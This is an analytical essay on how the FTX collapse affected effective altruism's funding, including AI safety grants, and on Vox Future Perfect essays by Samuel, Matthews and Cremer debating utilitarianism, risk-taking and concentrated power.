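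Forum members disagreed over whether that was enough. One argued that Open Philanthropy should spend considerably more over the next year or so. Another replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project deserved funding, and suggested three-month exit grants to help people move on. A third proposed asking the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, and starting with those. The fund's staff and regrantors had already spent months assessing the projects, and much of that work would otherwise be wasted. But this proposal also meant trusting choices they had made quickly, when money was plentiful.

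### What Future Perfect told its readers

In his December essay on how EA had let Bankman-Fried happen, Matthews wrote that dozens of worthwhile organisations that had no part in the crimes had lost money and suffered serious damage to their reputations. The fund's records support his claim about lost money, and "dozens" was, if anything, an underestimate. Matthews blamed the lack of any separation between Bankman-Fried and his charities. He argued that if Bankman-Fried had handed his fortune to an outside foundation, his downfall would not have tainted the groups the foundation supported.

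By contrast, Matthews called Open Philanthropy "a much more normal organization" and recommended its professionalism to the rest of the movement. Karnofsky's post supports the comparison, though the more important difference may have been financial. As Inside Philanthropy noted, Bankman-Fried had told The New York Times in October 2022 that his giving was "pay-as-we-go" because he wasn't liquid enough to set up an endowment. Moskovitz and Tuna had already put part of their wealth into foundations. Accountants and a human resources department would not have helped the Future Fund's grantees much once the money for their grants was gone. An outside foundation would not have fully protected them either if its endowment had come from customers' deposits.

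In defending longtermism, Matthews also wrote that the money from Bankman-Fried's charities and Open Philanthropy went "overwhelmingly" to preventing specific threats that could kill billions of people. That may have been true of the two funders combined, but it was too strong for the Future Fund alone. By the fund's own June figures, AI, pandemics and other catastrophes, and relations between great powers made up about $52 million of its $132 million, or roughly 40 per cent. The largest category was effective altruism itself, with $34 million. Some of that money supported work on those threats indirectly. A $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy, for instance, was partly for nuclear weapons policy.

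On 23 January 2023, six weeks after the essay, Karnofsky appeared on Vox's podcast The Gray Area, in the episode *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* (2023). Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, was the guest host, and the episode notes carried Vox's usual disclosure of the grant from the Bankman-Fried foundation. The summary lists EA's approach to giving, its relationship with utilitarianism and possible reforms. The reading list has four of Karnofsky's essays on ethics and reasoning but not his post about funding after FTX. Karnofsky was probably the person best placed to say which AI safety projects would survive, but the episode presented him mainly as a thinker about EA's morals.

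Future Perfect scattered its coverage of the funding through discussions of what had gone wrong with EA. That was defensible for a general audience in the weeks after a huge fraud. But although Future Perfect had long treated AI risk as one of its main subjects, the funders' own posts were a better guide to who had lost what.

### How long the shortage lasted

Funding remained scarce in 2023, mostly for small projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to individuals, estimated that it was short by about $450,000 a month. Several new funders appeared, including Manifund and Lightspeed Grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the commitments of four of them at between $8.5 million and $9.7 million for the year, but it was unclear how much of that was additional money. The LessWrong post estimated that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed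 mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. That was close to the Future Fund's total giving to the field.

Open Philanthropy then grew enough to make the loss look small. It became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, which it said reflected a move from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising several major donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported commitments of $352 million in August 2026 alone, about eleven times the LessWrong estimate for the Future Fund's AI safety grants.

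| Period | Funder | AI safety funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | About $46 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
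| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | On track for over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |

The two figures for 2024 differ largely because the LessWrong post counted research on risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient Giving also included security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). The increase between 2023 and 2025 is therefore smaller than it first appears in the table. Still, by Coefficient Giving's measure, the total doubled in 2025 and was on course to nearly triple in 2026.

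AI safety funding had recovered, but the field was not much less dependent on one source. Open Philanthropy supplied about 57 per cent of the $111.2 million that the LessWrong post counted for 2024. Coefficient Giving's wider group of donors may reduce the risk from one donor's fortune collapsing, but applicants still depend on a single organisation's judgement.

Small grants recovered less evenly. The 2026 survey *AI safety funder bulletin* described one organisation that had begun making fast grants to individuals and new projects that year. It also warned of possible delays at an older fund that was in a "transitional period". That fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to the same kinds of applicant.

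## Future Perfect's essays on effective altruism's responsibility

Between November 2022 and early 2023, Future Perfect published three essays on whether effective altruism shared the blame for Bankman-Fried. The three writers disagreed about the cause. Sigal Samuel looked at the career advice Bankman-Fried had followed. Dylan Matthews blamed the movement's philosophers, a donor who was too close to the charities he funded, and utilitarianism without side constraints. Carla Zoe Cremer, an Oxford doctoral student and guest writer, thought philosophy mattered less than the concentration of power among a few people.

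### Samuel on the movement's teaching

Vox published Samuel's *Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried. Now it's facing a moral reckoning* on 16 November 2022, the same day as Piper's interview. Samuel traced Bankman-Fried's career to a lunch he had as a student with William MacAskill. Bankman-Fried wanted to work on animal welfare, but MacAskill persuaded him that he would do more good by earning to give. Samuel wrote that Bankman-Fried had to all appearances remained a committed effective altruist, in a passage that appears in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022).

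Nishad Singh of FTX once said that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA" because all its employees and funding came from the movement. Cremer saw the recruitment herself in 2018, when she was finishing a biology degree and a senior EA suggested that she move across the Atlantic to trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes. She flew to Oxford for a trial with Bankman-Fried. All the candidates were EAs picked by a central figure in the movement. Bankman-Fried's team kept disappearing to nap or to compare notes on the candidates, and halfway through the day she gave up on joining.

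EA also improved Bankman-Fried's reputation. Fisher's *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (2022), a profile that the venture capital firm Sequoia published two months before the collapse, presented him as living by "a calculus of altruistic impact". After the collapse, MacAskill admitted that some of FTX's goodwill had come from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and wrote that he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud".

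All this supports the first half of Samuel's title, but it doesn't explain why Bankman-Fried took his customers' deposits. MacAskill had recommended a well-paid job. Matthews later pointed out that a trader who earns to give takes a job somebody else would have filled, whereas Bankman-Fried built companies and created risks that would not otherwise have existed. The distinction is useful but less clear-cut than Matthews made it. If more money always does more good, the reasoning that favours a trading salary over a charity job also favours founding an exchange over a trading salary.

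Samuel also asked whether Bankman-Fried had reasoned that his giving would do enough good to justify risking customers' savings. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine helped inspire EA, took up her question in Common Dreams (2022). Singer noted that by June the Future Fund had given away less than 1 per cent of what Bankman-Fried was thought to be worth. If he was stealing in order to give, he had given little by then, though the fund was only four months old.

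MacAskill answered that EA had stressed honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years, and that a clear-thinking member "should strongly oppose" ends-justify-the-means reasoning. Justin Weinberg, who wrote the Daily Nous post, accepted that EA is compatible with side constraints in principle, but thought that in practice it was close to utilitarianism and that nobody should be surprised when it led to such reasoning. Bankman-Fried had also professed a commitment to honesty, so a written commitment can't settle the matter.

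### Matthews's diagnosis

Matthews wrote as a member of the effective altruism (EA) movement who had pledged a tenth of his income to effective charities. In his Vox essay of 12 December, he wrote that seeing so much of himself in Bankman-Fried kept him awake. Both had grown up in college towns among left-leaning intellectuals and had discovered utilitarianism young, and then EA.

He began by rejecting two common explanations. He thought earning to give still made sense for most high-paying jobs. He did not blame longtermism either, because people can want to prevent a pandemic without a theory about trillions of future people.

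Matthews defended the use of billionaires' money by arguing that an American campaign has few other sources of funding if no large corporation stands to profit from it. Unions represented 20.1 per cent of workers in 1983 but only 10.3 per cent in 2021, and even the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to them, got only 14 per cent of its funding from unions in 2021. The legal campaign behind *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended lawful school segregation, began with a fund endowed by a banking heir. Matthews acknowledged the scholar Megan Ming Francis's argument that the same fund had steered the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, away from its fight against lynching, but he still preferred that the fund had given the money.

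That is a good argument for taking rich people's money, but it doesn't justify depending on two donors, which Matthews himself had warned about in August. A movement can take money from billionaires and still limit how much of its budget comes from any one of them.

Matthews first blamed the dominance of philosophers in EA. Academic philosophy rewards surprising conclusions, and he thought EA had let philosophical thought experiments influence real decisions. He cited Nick Bostrom's argument that utilitarians should prioritize colonizing the galaxy, which Matthews considered a worthwhile exercise but no basis for policy. He proposed that funders say plainly that they were fighting specific threats to humanity, which he thought most of them already were.

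Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, replied on the EA Forum the same day in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* (2022). He correctly pointed out that if the funding decisions were already sensible, Matthews was complaining about how EA talked rather than what it did. A commenter on the post made a better version of the complaint, arguing that researchers have an incentive to overstate the importance of their specialities, so money that could buy mosquito nets is spent on research into infinite ethics or the idea that we live in a simulation. Chappell answered that everyone overrates their own work, and that tenure committees don't reward importance anyway. This dispute has little to do with why FTX's customers lost their money.

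Commenters also objected to Matthews's complaint about the lack of distance between Bankman-Fried and his charities. One replied that regranting had made the Future Fund more decentralised than Open Philanthropy. Another asked what EA was supposed to do about a donor who wanted control, since "He who has the gold makes the rules". Matthews had not claimed that more distance would have stopped the theft.

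Matthews's most serious criticism was of utilitarianism. He gave the example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save several others. A utilitarian who accepts the killing is "biting the bullet". A more sensible one notices that nobody would go to a hospital that did this, or adds a side constraint against killing. Matthews compared Bankman-Fried with Leon Trotsky, who justified terror by the good that the revolution would bring and helped to create the state that later murdered him. He thought it increasingly likely that Bankman-Fried had committed his misconduct "precisely because he believed in utilitarianism and effective altruism".

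### The double-or-nothing bet

Matthews's main evidence was a bet that the economist Tyler Cowen put to Bankman-Fried in a March 2022 interview. The bet had a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing double or nothing. He said yes, with a small caveat.

His answer follows from maximizing expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The London Review of Books' review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book on Bankman-Fried, gives a simple example. A donor with $25,000 could back a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving seven billion lives, which is an expected seven lives saved. If it normally costs $5,000 to save a life, the project is worth $35,000. On this reasoning the donor should back it,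 even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

If the present world has a value of 1, one round of Cowen's bet has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ, but the chance that anything survives is only 0.51ⁿ, because the player must win every round.

| Rounds | Expected value | Chance that anything survives | Number of Earths if it does |
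|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 |

After ten rounds, the average outcome is 22 per cent better than the starting point, but in about 839 cases out of 840 nothing is left. The average rises only because the one surviving case contains 1,024 Earths.

An expected-value maximizer would always play another round, because each round offers 2 per cent more on average, however many Earths there are, and earlier luck does not change the odds. Cowen objected that this leads almost certainly to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Matthews called the problem the St. Petersburg paradox, after an older puzzle about a game whose expected payout is infinite although most players win very little.

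Anyone who values a second Earth at less than about 96 per cent of the first should refuse even one round of the bet, because 0.51 × 1.96 is just under 1. Many people would also refuse because they care more about avoiding extinction than about doubling the population. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Avram Hiller listed the assumptions that make classical utilitarians vulnerable here, including neutrality about risk and a refusal to ignore tiny probabilities. He thought they would have to give up at least one of these assumptions or accept that FTX might have been a worthwhile gamble that went wrong.

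Trading may have encouraged the habit. A firm that makes thousands of small bets with a slight edge can expect to come out ahead, because it can survive its losses and they tend to average out. That stops working when the firm stakes everything on each bet.

### Whether this reasoning caused the fraud

Matthews connected the bet to FTX by citing an account, unconfirmed when he wrote, of what Caroline Ellison had told Alameda's staff. She reportedly described a choice in early summer 2022 between letting Alameda default and using FTX customers' money to save it. The researcher David Dalrymple saw this as double or nothing, because taking the deposits would either save both companies or lose both, while leaving them alone would lose only Alameda.

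If the two companies were equally valuable, the gamble would break even for their owners at a 50 per cent chance of success, but that calculation leaves out the customers, who could lose their savings and had nothing to gain. This weakens the comparison with Cowen's bet, in which everyone shares the risk and the reward. The account also did not show that Ellison and Bankman-Fried had estimated any odds, and executives with no interest in moral philosophy have also used clients' money to hide losses. Peter Easton traced the deposits and found that they had paid for ordinary investments as well as the rescue.

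Hiller added that Bankman-Fried had put FTX's chance of success at about 20 per cent and thought it worth trying anyway. Many founders accept such odds, usually with money from investors who know the risk.

Stronger evidence came at the trial in October 2023, when Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried had called himself a utilitarian and told her that rules against lying and stealing did not fit that theory. She also said he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if the other result made it more than twice as good. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to blame him, but her account fits what he had told Cowen before anyone was under suspicion. Matthews's "precisely because" went beyond what he could show in December 2022. It now seems likely that utilitarian reasoning made the fraud easier for Bankman-Fried to justify, though greed,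 panic or overconfidence might have been enough without it.

Chappell rejected even this much blame for the theory. He wrote that no philosophical view made Bankman-Fried's decisions wise, because they had plainly not maximized happiness. Another commenter argued that a competent utilitarian would have expected to be caught and counted the harm to the causes he supported. Both replies explain why the fraud was bad utilitarianism, but not why somebody clever who had thought about utilitarianism for years could still talk himself into it.

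Eric Schliesser, another philosopher, had complained about this kind of defence a month earlier in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022). He argued that when utilitarian projects go wrong, utilitarians blame misguided practitioners or the wrong version of the theory and never ask whether something in the theory keeps producing such people. Weinberg replied that crude versions of other moral theories also do harm, including the belief that God has ordered a crusade. That is a fair defence of utilitarianism as philosophy, but it is less useful to a movement that teaches ambitious young people to maximize. Such a movement needs rules that still work when a member reasons badly.

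Matthews and Chappell nearly agreed on that practical point. Chappell described FTX's mistake as appointing a "philosopher-king", and thought the problem was having a king at all. He wanted EA to respect accounting, oversight and older advisers who understood institutions. Some of his readers feared that this would overload the movement with paperwork, and one replied that new, risk-tolerant organisations keep outperforming cautious ones. Another answered that start-ups can break things with less harm to themselves than charities, which depend on their reputations. The most useful comment distinguished transparency from both caution and bureaucracy, since an organisation can take large risks and still tell people what it is doing.

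Defector dismissed Matthews's essay as "an arrogant defense of EA and its priors". The criticism has some merit. Matthews ended by urging EAs to keep the faith, citing an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations it had directed to four groups had saved about 159,000 lives since 2009. He had donated tens of thousands of dollars to GiveWell's top charities himself, and he absolved the kind of giving he had taken part in. But he told readers where he stood, and while he defended EA's purpose, he criticized its culture, calling the movement "deeply immature and myopic" and condemning a version of the theory that had attracted him when he was young.

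### Cremer on concentrated power

Cremer disagreed with Matthews about the cause. In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she wrote that EA relied on individuals with good intentions when it needed institutions that could catch their mistakes. She did not think longtermism or too strong an attachment to utilitarianism was the root of the trouble. She blamed EA's members for failing to build a movement in which they could be "wrong safely", rather than for misjudging Bankman-Fried.

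She had warned about this before. "Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper she wrote with the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp, argued that people reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking and that a fair process should decide. Some EAs urged them not to publish because they feared the paper would reduce donations to the movement. About a dozen others thanked her privately, and one admitted they had been too afraid to speak publicly. In May 2022 she said on a podcast that EA had "a great hunger for and blindness to power".

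In February 2022, nine months before the collapse, Cremer took a list of reforms to MacAskill's office and spent an hour arguing for them. She wanted rewards for disagreeing with leaders, incentives for whistleblowers, reports on conflicts of interest, less reliance on EA donors and democratic control of grants. MacAskill told her that opinion among the leadership was quite diverse. By her account, nobody adopted any of the reforms.

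She also described a document leaked to her in 2019 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body. It was a draft system for scoring EA conference attendees by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". An average IQ lowered a person's score, and an IQ had to be above 120 to raise it. Work on global poverty or climate change scored low, while work on AI or for EA organisations scored highest. The person responsible told her they had dropped the idea. The abandoned draft is weak evidence of how the Centre treated anyone, but it shows whom some of its leaders wanted to attract.

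Of her reforms, democratic grant-making would probably have helped least. The Future Fund's regranting had already spread decisions among more people, but recipients still lost their funding because all the money came from one man. A wider range of donors would have protected them much better. Whistleblowing might have helped most. According to a commenter under Chappell's post, most of the EAs who helped to found Alameda had left, partly over bad governance and a lack of ethics. A safe way to report those concerns might have made the movement more careful about Bankman-Fried, even if the people who left knew nothing about customers' deposits. But EA would still have had no authority over FTX. The company's new chief executive told Congress that there was "absolute concentration of control in the hands of a very small group" there.

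Cremer acknowledged that standard safeguards can fail, noting that Enron had thorough conflict-of-interest reports and evaded them. Her larger proposal was for EA to test ways of making decisions collectively. Local groups would try online deliberation, think tanks would run citizens' assemblies, and Open Philanthropy would fund a new organisation to collect and publish the results. She cited experiments suggesting that larger, more varied groups tend to make better decisions. These methods could improve how EA chooses its priorities, but citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to finding a shortfall in a company's accounts.

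In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, Táíwò and Stein shared Cremer's concern about power and warned that the movement would become a "playground for wealthy donors" unless it changed course. Cremer extended the criticism to her publisher, listing Future Perfect among the outlets that EA donors had funded. She argued that spreading the movement's ideas through universities, think tanks and the press would eventually make those institutions less rigorous and less fair. Vox published this criticism in Future Perfect, with its usual disclosure of the grant.

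The argument continued outside Vox. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (March 2024), the philosopher Leif Wenar used the sentencing to call for putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial as well. Matthews, by contrast, had wanted to keep that philosophy and add the guardrails it lacked.
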